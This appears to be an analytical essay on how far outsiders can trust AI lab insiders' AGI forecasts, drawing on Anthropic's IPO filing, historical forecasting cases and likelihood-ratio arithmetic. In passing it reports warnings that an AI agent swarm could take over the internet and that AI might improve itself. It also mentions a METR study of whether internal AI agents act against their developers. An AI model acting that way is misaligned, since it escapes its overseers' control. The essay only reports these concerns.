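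Investors can sue over a false statement in a US share prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a statement of opinion can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion. US law protects some forecasts by listed companies from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to avoid predicting AGI by a certain year, whatever its founders believed.

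Anthropic had much less reason to hold back on warnings, because shareholders are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one it disclosed that never happened. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of over 250 pages. The difference shows that Anthropic's lawyers saw many ways its business could go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely its founders think any of them are.

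In the filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" without giving a date or a probability. This was also less specific than what insiders said in public. Alongside the filing, Ortutay cites Amodei's warning in September that an AI-led swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10 percent. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

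Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had made a more revealing claim to investors, that its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. A company that privately thought such AI was decades away would be taking a legal risk by making it central to its business plan. Anthropic also wrote that it might imminently reach its own threshold for dramatically faster research. These statements are good evidence that its leaders expect AI to take over much of its research soon, but weaker evidence about AGI across the economy.

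However, in a passage that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Anthropic also admitted that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. This may be another legal precaution. But if Anthropic can miss an acceleration while it is happening, its staff have less of a head start over outsiders than their access suggests.

Spending commitments are harder to fake than words. A version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed $518 billion in computing and infrastructure obligations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the total at $750 billion in October, and the November filing put it at $895 billion, though these totals may not all count the same things. Anthropic warned that it could be left paying for expensive, idle equipment if demand fell short, so it must expect strong demand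 to have taken on these obligations.

But a company could make similar commitments without expecting AGI, if it expected to keep selling programming tools to a growing number of customers. The November total covers about two decades, an average of roughly $45 billion a year, and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were already running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter.

Gruber argues that Anthropic's share sale makes sense only if the company is about to win a race to superintelligence. But Anthropic's value of almost $1 trillion in June was about 14 times its annual revenue rate in the third quarter, and investors often pay that much for a company whose revenue is growing quickly, even if they have no view on AGI. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that investors later paid $83 a share, above the expected range of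 $70 to $78.

Insiders' decisions about their own shares could be a better test. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that some existing shareholders planned to sell. A shareholder certain that Anthropic would soon automate most work might prefer to keep her shares. But she might also sell because most of her wealth was in one company, so a sale wouldn't prove that she doubted the company's forecasts.

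### Private and public statements compared

These documents do not suggest that insiders secretly expect AGI much later than they say, or that they privately agree it will come much sooner.

| Source and period | Written for a limited or legally protected audience | Said in public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2017–18 | AGI possible from 2023 to 2025 | Near-term AGI is a serious possibility | The private forecast was more precise |
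| Anthropic, 2023 | Models of 2025 and 2026 may automate much of the economy and decide the race | A model may resemble an educated person in two or three years | Similar dates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue of $174 billion in 2030 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | The private forecast suggests slower economic change |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI-assisted research is almost twice as fast | It is less than twice as fast | The private estimate was more precise |
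| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | AI may soon speed up research dramatically | AI could control a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months | The public warning was more specific |

The comparison is fairly good evidence of sincerity, especially at Anthropic, where the founders have said much the same thing to investors, regulators and the public for three years. It is much weaker evidence of private knowledge, because most of the reasons in these documents are trends that outsiders could follow, such as growing compute and better models. The main exception is Anthropic's account of how much of its own work AI now does, including how much code Claude writes, but the company had published much of that before it filed.

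### Why these documents became public

Musk's lawyers chose documents that could show OpenAI had broken a promise, and OpenAI's lawyers chose ones that could show Musk had agreed to what it did. The published emails are therefore not a random sample. If Sutskever sent a more sceptical forecast the following month, neither side had much reason to publish it. People who leak a pitch deck or a prospectus also have motives, such as attracting investors or embarrassing the company.

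Filings by other companies are less vulnerable to this problem, because those companies usually have no interest in promoting a lab's forecasts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found 999 US securities filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Such filings can reveal contracts a lab has kept quiet about. For example, InterCapital traces the terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX to SpaceX's filing. But knowing how many chips a lab has ordered doesn't tell a supplier when the lab expects AGI.

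The available documents are also weak evidence of what labs expect now. The most explicit forecast, Sutskever's, is from before GPT-1, when OpenAI was still working on video games. The most recent documents concern revenue, compute and risk. No public document appears to contain a dated internal AGI forecast from 2026, which would be the most useful kind of evidence.

Lawsuits filed in late 2026 do not seem to have produced any such exhibits either. Courts are slow to release this material. The Verge was still adding exhibits from Musk's case at the end of April 2026, more than two years after he first sued. If a new case moves at the same pace, the public may not learn what lab leaders are now telling one another about AGI until late 2028, after many of the short timelines have proved right or wrong.

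## How well insiders forecast earlier technologies

Most forecasts by today's lab employees are for dates that haven't arrived, but anyone can check older forecasts by people who had private data about a bomb, a fusion laser, a chip factory or a clinical trial. Their measurements were usually sound, and the errors in their forecasts mostly came from steps that nobody had measured yet.

### The Manhattan Project's own schedule

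According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, the scientists leading the American atomic bomb programme informally predicted in May 1942 that they would have six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by January 1944. They had four competing ways to make the explosive material and no clear favourite, and nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction. By December 1942, the schedule had slipped, and enough material for six bombs was expected in the first half of 1945. The project set off its first three bombs between 16 July and 9 August 1945, so half the predicted number took about 39 months instead of 26.

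Forecasts made in the project's last year were much more accurate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave his superiors a deadline of 1 August 1945 for the uranium bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that field tests in late 1944 eased doubts about the bomb's design. On 24 July 1945, Groves's *Plan of Operations* said the bomb should be ready to leave its Pacific base between 1 and 10 August. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

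The plutonium bomb was harder to predict because it relied on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium until it goes off. Nobody had tried this at full scale. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* estimated that the bomb would be as powerful as 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. The test in July produced the equivalent of roughly 20,000 tons. The project's leaders had predicted to within days when a bomb made of tested parts would be ready, but three months before the test they underestimated the power of a bomb that used an untested step by a factor of at least three.

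The project was secret, so there are no outside forecasts to compare with these.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

After the war, insiders and outsiders both tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves said 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this estimate to conversations with the American companies that had built the project's plants. The companies knew how many suppliers, precision parts and skilled workers the work had needed, and most thought Soviet industry could not provide them. A DuPont official recalled that when his company built an ammonia plant in Moscow, the workers let the machinery "pound itself to death".

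Two Manhattan Project physicists, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, estimated in March 1946 that a determined country could copy the bomb in about five years (*Science Striking Twelve*, Time). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reviews the estimates made by the CIA, many of whose analysts had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) collects forecasts from people with less access.

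| Forecaster | Forecast made | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 |
| Seitz and Bethe | March 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Many specialists on Soviet politics | 1948 | 1953 to 1958 |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine | 1948 | 1954 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than all of these forecasts. People from the same secret project had given dates 14 years apart, and Groves, who knew more than almost anyone about building a bomb, was furthest off.

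Groves and the companies had measured how hard the bomb had been for Americans to build. They had no such data about the Soviets, who had help from spies and German scientists and knew from the start that a bomb could work. Groves could also have read his own evidence differently. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, if they already had the basic plans. The Soviets did have stolen information, their first bomb used plutonium, and Carpenter's lower figure of four years was almost exactly right.

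The CIA also used the American project's timeline to forecast the first Soviet bomb. In June 1947, its analysts thought the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 more months to test a bomb, so the analysts added 31 months and got January 1950, which they called the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that.

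Their main mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviets had. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining new deposits in the Urals. The analysts had evidence of this from a source at an East German factory, who reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could only be for making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore to produce that much. Three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test, they were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

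Staff at a frontier lab could make the same mistake about a rival. They know how much compute and effort a result took at their own company, but another lab may find a way to get it with less, or copy it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 surprised many frontier lab staff in this way.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small gold cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. Its builders wanted to reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases at least as much energy as the laser delivers.

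The NIF team planned its first ignition attempt for late 2010 and aimed to succeed by September 2012. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes what the team knew beforehand. In tests, only 6 percent of the laser energy had escaped from the cylinder, well below the team's limit of 15 percent, and the team concluded that 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules of laser energy would be enough for ignition. But the tests used plastic stand-ins for the fuel capsules, so the team relied on computer simulations to predict how a real capsule would collapse. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, said in both 2005 and 2009 that ignition in 2010 was unlikely.

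JASON was right about 2010, but the NIF team stayed confident. In January 2012, Mike Dunne, NIF's director for fusion energy, expected ignition in about nine months (Hatcher 2012, *PW 2012*). That March, *Laser fusion nears crucial milestone* (Hand 2012) reported that experiments had reached 10 percent of the conditions thought necessary, up from 1 percent 18 months earlier. This was impressive progress, but another tenfold gain at the same rate would have taken until September 2013, almost a year later than Dunne expected.

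At the end of May 2012, the figure was still 10 percent. The government had asked ten outside reviewers to examine the team's results, and none of those who gave an estimate thought ignition was likely that year (reports summarised in Crandall 2012, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*). The reviewers praised the laser and the measurements. But the simulations had predicted ignition, or something close to it, and the capsules did not behave as predicted. The design required a capsule to collapse at 370 kilometres a second, but above about 300 its shell began to mix with the fuel and spoil the reaction. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* reports that an official later admitted the whole schedule had assumed the simulations were "a good guide".

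The reviewers and the managers had seen much the same data, so access to data can't explain why the reviewers forecast better. JASON had reached a similar view in 2005, four years before the laser was finished. The reviewers and JASON both had less to lose than the managers by saying the plan would fail.

Outsiders did worse over a longer period. Several of the 2012 reviewers were optimistic about ignition within a few years, but it took ten. A government review in 2016 questioned whether NIF would ever reach ignition. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at another government laboratory, had argued in 1995 that the design could not work, and he said in AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) that the review confirmed his prediction. NIF reached ignition on 5 December 2022, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light,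 and has since done so several more times.

This time the insiders' forecast was good. A few days before the experiment, a model that combined simulations with results from past shots gave a 50.2 percent chance of ignition, according to LLNL, the laboratory that runs NIF. The same model gave 17.3 percent for the design that had set the previous record, in August 2021. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) put the probability before the shot above 70 percent. One success isn't enough to tell which figure was better, but either was far more useful than the forecasts of 2012. The team no longer had to trust the simulations alone, because after the August 2021 shot it had fired the same design several times and measured how much the results varied.

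In 2012, Dunne also said that a pilot power plant could be running by the early 2020s, but nobody has built one. The plant would have needed to get more than 50 times as much energy out of each shot as it put in, and to fire 15 times a second.

### Intel's 10-nanometre chips

The computer chip industry is a better comparison for AI labs in one respect, because chipmakers repeat the same kind of step. Every few years, Intel moved to a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors. Burt (2015) wrote in *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* that Intel's schedule ran "like clockwork" from 2007.

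According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, Intel originally promised its next manufacturing process, the 10-nanometre one, for 2015. Other reports give late 2016 as the original date for volume production. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, moved the launch to the second half of 2017 and said he was "talking about millions of units". In April 2018, he moved volume production to 2019. Laptops with the new chips went on sale in large numbers in late 2019.

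Intel had excellent private data on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, but it didn't know how quickly it could fix problems in its complicated 10 nm process. In 2018, Krzanich said the yield was improving more slowly than Intel had expected (AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). Intel's engineers had tried to pack in 2.7 times as many transistors as before, which meant exposing some parts of a wafer to light up to six times to draw a single feature.

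Small faults add up quickly in such a process. As an invented example, suppose a chip has 50 critical features and each exposure works 99.8 percent of the time. Then 82 percent of chips work if each feature needs two exposures, but only 61 percent work if each needs five. An engineer who had seen only the simpler process could know the exact reliability of each exposure and still expect too many working chips from the new one.

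Outsiders could see some of Intel's trouble without any yield data. SemiAccurate's *Intel guts 10nm to get it out the door* says the site first noticed problems in the previous generation, when Intel's graphics processors were 200 megahertz slower than before. It dismissed Intel's claim to have shipped 10-nanometre chips in 2017 as a publicity stunt, and gave the last quarter of 2019 as the best case for genuine shipments. The site was right about the delay, although it is hostile to Intel and might have predicted one anyway.

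### Researchers forecasting their own trials

The best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers collected hundreds of forecasts before anyone knew the results. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked people who had just registered a trial how likely it was to succeed, to recruit enough patients and to finish on time. They received 740 replies and compared the forecasts with actual outcomes where they could check them.

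They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. They also scored a simple rule that gives every trial the rate for trials in general.

| Event | Average forecast | Actual rate | Investigators' score | General rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
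| Statistically significant result | 60 percent | 43 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 79 percent | 43 percent | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishing on time | 72 percent | 13 percent | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators knew their treatments, hospitals and staff, but they would have forecast their finishing dates much better by ignoring that knowledge. It was more useful for predicting scientific results. When one trial succeeded and another failed, the investigator on the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about 76 percent of the time. For finishing on time, the equivalent figure was 55 percent, little better than chance.

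Trial recruitment depends on how many suitable patients turn up and agree to take part, which investigators rarely measure beforehand. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* cites a joke among researchers, known as Lasagna's Law, that the supply of patients drops as soon as a trial starts and recovers once it ends. It also says that planners tend to base their estimates on past successes.

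Only about 17 percent of the investigators surveyed replied. Drug companies sponsored few of the trials without a non-commercial partner, so company forecasts may be better. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* argues that forecasts in the late stages of drug development are fairly reliable taken together. In cancer trials, for example, new treatments do better than old ones about as often as they do worse, as expected if researchers run trials only when they don't know which treatment is better.

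### The inside view and the outside view

Benjamin and colleagues call the missed dates an example of the planning fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people make this mistake because they usually take an inside view, estimating how long each step of their own plan will take. An outside view starts from how long similar projects took.

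Kahneman once helped write a school course on decision-making. His team members' guesses of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they guessed, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on school courses, how other teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and that none had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't used it.

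Inside-view forecasts tend to be too early because a plan includes only the problems its author has thought of. If a project has ten parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is only 35 percent. This can't explain Groves's mistake, which was to predict too late a date. He was forecasting someone else's project, and he could list the obstacles more easily than he could imagine how the Soviets would get round them.

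An outside view of AI depends heavily on which earlier projects the forecaster considers similar. The first atomic bombs took about 1.5 times as long as forecast in May 1942, and Intel's chips took about twice as long as forecast in July 2015. Ignition took more than 14 times as long as Dunne expected in January 2012. If a lab employee expects a superhuman AI researcher in a year, those ratios give 18 months, two years or more than 14 years.

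Those ratios are also too pessimistic for insiders in general, because people remember famous failures. Every Intel process that arrived on schedule after 2007 was a successful insider forecast, but hardly anyone writes about those. The clinical trials are the only case here in which someone chose the forecasts before knowing their outcomes. The other cases are better evidence of why insiders err than of how often they do.

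### Which of these conditions AI research meets

Insiders forecast best when they were repeating a familiar step and had measured how it usually went, as with the uranium bomb in 1945 and NIF in 2022. A short horizon helped but wasn't enough, since Dunne was forecasting only nine months ahead and was still wrong. Insiders did worst when many parts had to work together for the first time, or when they judged a rival's project from their own experience.

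Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing, a problem familiar to companies that test self-driving cars. If a car drives a million miles without a serious failure, its makers can be 95 percent confident only that such failures happen less than about once every 333,000 miles. In general, after n successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. An AI that completes 1,000 research tasks without a ruinous mistake could therefore still make one in every 333 tasks. At that rate, a project of 500 such tasks would have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one ruinous mistake.

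| What a lab employee forecasts | What the lab has already done | What it has not tested | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model's pretraining loss | Predicted and measured it for earlier models | Whether a new method changes the trend | Intel before and during the 10-nanometre process |
| A superhuman AI researcher | Automated most coding and some research | Whether AI can do all of the research without people | NIF in 2012 |
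| A rival's next model | Followed its releases and the rumours about it | The rival's private methods | The Soviet bomb |
| AGI across the economy | Sold models to many businesses | Most jobs, from start to finish | NIF's planned power plant |

OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss belongs in the first row, which covers the forecasts where insiders deserve the most trust. Many short timelines depend on forecasts of the kind in the second row, where the lab has measured many of the parts but has not yet seen them work together.

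AI labs have some advantages over NIF. NIF's record in early 2012 was 57 shots in a month, and each needed a carefully made target. A lab can run far more small experiments, and it can give an AI a whole research project at any time to see where it gets stuck. Company leaders' recent AI forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, so experience with AI gives less reason to expect delays than these cases do.

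But company leaders were mostly forecasting the next few models, a kind of repeated step that insiders usually predict well. Livermore's forecasts of ignition became reliable only after the team had come close to ignition and had fired the same design several times. A lab would be in a similar position if its AI had nearly completed whole research projects without help and staff had recorded enough attempts to know how often the AI failed and why.

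## How much weight outsiders should give insider testimony

An outsider who hears a lab employee say that AGI is near usually can't check the records behind the claim. But she can consider how likely he would be to say so if it were false. If he would say it almost regardless of whether it was true, his statement should hardly change her view, however honest and well informed he is.

### From a statement to a probability

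The likelihood ratio measures how much weight outsiders should give an insider's statement. It is the chance of hearing the statement if the insider's claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. Outsiders multiply their old odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose an outsider gives a 30 percent chance to AGI within some period, which is odds of 3 to 7. She guesses that an insider would say "soon" 90 percent of the time if AGI is that close, and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. When an insider says "soon," she multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her odds rise to 4.5 to 7, which is a probability of about 39 percent.

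The 60 percent is the hardest number to choose, but thinking about who joins the labs can help. In the earlier invented example, selection alone produced a lab where 60 percent of the staff expected AGI soon, and they would say "soon" even if it wasn't. The 90 percent then means that, if AGI is near, private evidence persuades three-quarters of the other 40 percent.

If an outsider starts with a 30 percent estimate that AGI is near and multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each insider who says "soon," ten insiders take her to about 96 percent. That treats their statements as independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten count as only about 1.8 independent statements, which raises her estimate to about 47 percent. (This use of effective sample size is an approximation.) One audited measurement that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't would take her from 30 to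 63 percent.

These inputs are all illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the 30 percent starting point and the 90 percent chance of hearing "soon" if AGI is near.

| Chance of hearing "soon" if AGI is not near | Likelihood ratio | After one statement | After ten, with errors correlated at 0.5 | After ten, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3 | 56 percent | 76 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
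| 60 percent | 1.5 | 39 percent | 47 percent | 96 percent |
| 80 percent | 1.125 | 33 percent | 35 percent | 58 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |

With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, lowering the correlation between the statements from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the probability after ten statements from 47 to 65 percent, while raising the correlation to 0.8 would reduce the probability to 41 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach only 14 percent after one statement and 31 percent after the audited measurement.

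By the same numbers, an insider's doubt is surprisingly informative. An insider would fail to say "soon" 10 percent of the time if AGI is near and 40 percent of the time if it isn't, so hearing a doubter should cut the outsider's estimate that AGI is near from 30 to about 10 percent. This calculation holds only if the outsider picked the insider at random. A lab with thousands of employees will always have some doubters, so a journalist who looks for one will find one whether or not AGI is near.

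### Defer, discount or wait for data

People who follow the labs disagree about how much weight to give what insiders say, and some think outsiders should largely believe it. Mowshowitz argues that people with inside information were already "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled should not have surprised anyone. He thinks people who changed their minds a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

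A statement by OpenAI's chief scientist offers a rough test of this position. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed until AI was improving itself, but he did not describe the results. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI published its loss curve, which showed that loss had fallen much faster since February. He may have had other results in mind, but anyone who believed him in September learned about the faster progress before those who waited for the figures.

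Pachocki also recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale. He was right, and this was more than a year before OpenAI released o1. But he told this story three years later, so outsiders can't tell how many other results convinced him of something that turned out to be wrong. He admits that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

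Deferring to insiders has therefore worked fairly well for claims about how fast AI is improving. It is much less helpful for predicting when AGI will arrive, partly because outsiders have to decide which insiders to believe. Amodei, for example, expects AGI much earlier than Erdil does.

Others think outsiders should give company leaders' statements almost no weight. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls their warnings a misdirection play that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps them avoid government oversight. He cites the writer Brian Merchant, who calls such talk doom marketing, in which executives exaggerate what AI can do, for good or ill, to attract investors and customers. He also cites the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks the executives sincerely hold strange beliefs they picked up from Silicon Valley intellectual movements. If either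 explanation is right, executives would talk this way whether or not AGI was near.

This argument can lower the likelihood ratio to 1, but not easily below 1. An outsider who accepts it completely should stay at 30 percent. To go lower, she would need a reason to think executives are more likely to predict AGI when it is far away than when it is near.

The argument also applies best to chief executives speaking in public, the people Barrett criticises. An engineer who answers an evaluator's questions in confidence has less to gain from exaggerating. Barrett says that if Amodei believes AI development must slow down, he should slow down his own company. Anthropic has done so slightly, by delaying pretraining of its next model. The delay is some evidence against Merchant's explanation, because the company lost time in a close race. It is not evidence against Newport's, because an executive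 who was sincere but mistaken would also slow down.

A third group ignores what insiders say and relies on published data. Greenblatt (2025), for example, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he checked them against METR's measurements, an analysis anyone could repeat without trusting a lab. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

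Published data arrives late, and labs choose much of what to publish. The AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions show how much this delay and selection can matter. In the project's April update, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of METR's public measurements and the performance of released models. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Their largest revision came in November, after METR had seen Anthropic's private records.

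That revision also shows how hard it is to avoid testimony altogether. Anthropic's benchmark scores are data, but METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup is testimony too, even if METR has less to gain than Anthropic from a high figure.

Forecasters can check how much they depend on testimony by running the same forecast without it. Lifland and colleagues did something close to this when they extrapolated how much research uplift each extra point on the ECI brings. When they accepted the uplift that lab staff reported, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in December 2027. When they instead rejected the staff's account of the past year, by assuming that AI had automated no meaningful amount of research a year earlier and that all the speedup had come since, they forecast July 2027. So someone who distrusts those reports can't assume that removing them would lengthen the timeline.

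### Counting the same evidence once

Insiders read the same benchmark scores and research papers as everyone else. When an employee says there is a 70 percent chance of AGI within some period, part of that figure comes from public trends, part from his earlier assumptions and part from private evidence. An outsider who has already used the public trends to reach her own estimate of 30 percent should adjust only for the private evidence.

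An outsider can isolate the effect of an insider's private evidence by asking what he would forecast without it. If he would say 60 percent instead of 70, the evidence has moved his odds from 6:4 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of about 1.56. Applying that ratio to her own forecast of 30 percent gives 40 percent. If she had treated his whole forecast as new evidence and multiplied her odds by 7/3, she would have reached 50 percent.

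She has to guess the 60 percent, but a forecast the employee may have published before he joined could help, as could forecasts from outsiders who share his assumptions. If his current forecast is no shorter than theirs, his private evidence probably hasn't moved him much.

The same mistake can happen when a lab hints at a result and later publishes it. Suppose an insider's statement moves an outsider from 30 to 39 percent, and two months later an audited measurement with a likelihood ratio of 4 appears. If the statement and the measurement are independent, she should go to 72 percent. If the insider was describing that same measurement, she should apply only the measurement to her original 30 percent, which gives 63 percent. This is consistent with how little Mowshowitz changed his mind after METR's assessment, since he had already taken the labs at their word. The assessment should still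 have moved him somewhat, because it made exaggeration by the labs less likely.

### What makes a statement worth more

The best way to estimate a likelihood ratio is from a record of past forecasts. Suppose an employee has answered 20 questions about whether his lab would achieve some result within six months. He predicted success for nine of the ten results the lab achieved, but also for six of the ten it didn't. His ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An article that mentioned only the nine successes he predicted would make him look like an excellent forecaster.

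Few insiders have a record that anyone could score like this. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is part of a website that tracks dated public predictions, including some by Amodei and Hassabis, and links later news to them. One of these predictions is Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Even at Anthropic, whose staff use AI far more than most, Claude probably didn't write 90 percent of new code until after May 2026, so Amodei was right about the direction but probably at least five months late.

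A forecast needs a date and a clear outcome before anyone can score it. Pachocki wrote in September that the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three years, and nothing that happens in 2027 could prove him wrong. His November forecast ties further transformative abilities to a range of pretraining loss. It is easier to check, provided OpenAI keeps publishing its losses and people can agree on what counts as transformative.

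Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight, because the speaker had a reason not to make them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the code Claude wrote in late 2025 was somewhat worse than its engineers' code. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it is unlikely to have invented this. But a small admission can also make a larger claim more persuasive, and this one appeared alongside the claim that AI was beginning to build itself.

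Outsiders can't always tell whether a statement goes against a lab's interest. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want AI development to slow down because they are spending money so quickly, even though a slowdown looks costly for a company that sells AI. Outsiders should give a lab's call for a slowdown extra weight only if they have some idea of what the lab would gain from it.

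When insiders sacrifice something to act on their claims, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, that is evidence that they believe those claims. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, since an employee who stakes his savings on AGI by 2028 may be overconfident.

### Turning testimony into evidence

#### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to labs can replace many insiders' impressions with one measurement, but the labs may keep the evidence behind it secret. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence for its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

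The difference probably comes from the questions being studied. The earlier study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about research speed is more likely to show rivals how to train better models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. The evidence most useful to forecasters may therefore be the hardest for evaluators to publish.

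METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Such disclosures reveal almost none of a lab's secrets and show readers where they have to take METR's word. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR acknowledged that readers had to do this "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator could read the same records and reach its own conclusion, but more people would then see the secrets. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators read the full assessment without publishing it.

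Evaluators are also short of staff. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and can't keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. An assessment that takes 11 weeks at one company is hard to repeat at every lab for each new model.

#### Published loss curves

A loss curve is easier to produce, and a lab can update it with every model. It shows competitors where the lab stands, as Pachocki accepted, but not how it got there. However, it does not capture any progress from reinforcement learning.

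Mowshowitz argues that the most useful information is how loss changes between one lab's own models, so it matters little at first that losses aren't comparable across labs. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside knowledge, that METR's unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's losses. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the assessment came out. If Calvin was right, some of what Anthropic redacted was not too dangerous to publish, and outsiders have reason to press for more of the redacted material.

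#### Reports to California

Under SB 53, labs send reports on the models they use internally to the California Office of Emergency Services. Rivals can't read these reports, so labs give up little secrecy apart from the risk of a leak. But the reports help outside forecasters only if the state passes on what it learns, and they cover risks rather than how fast AI is improving. They are due only every three months, which is longer than the 2.5 months of foresight that Buck thinks a lab job provides, so some of the information would be out of date even if the state published each report immediately.

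#### Recorded staff forecasts

Labs could ask their employees for probabilities on dated questions every quarter and publish the results. This would show how much insiders disagree, whether their views change after they join, and how accurate their forecasts are. It would reveal less than an audit, because a forecast doesn't include the experiments behind it. A forecast of the next model's scores could help a rival, so a lab might publish those only after releasing the model. In the meantime, it could give them to an outside body so that nobody could secretly remove the inaccurate ones.

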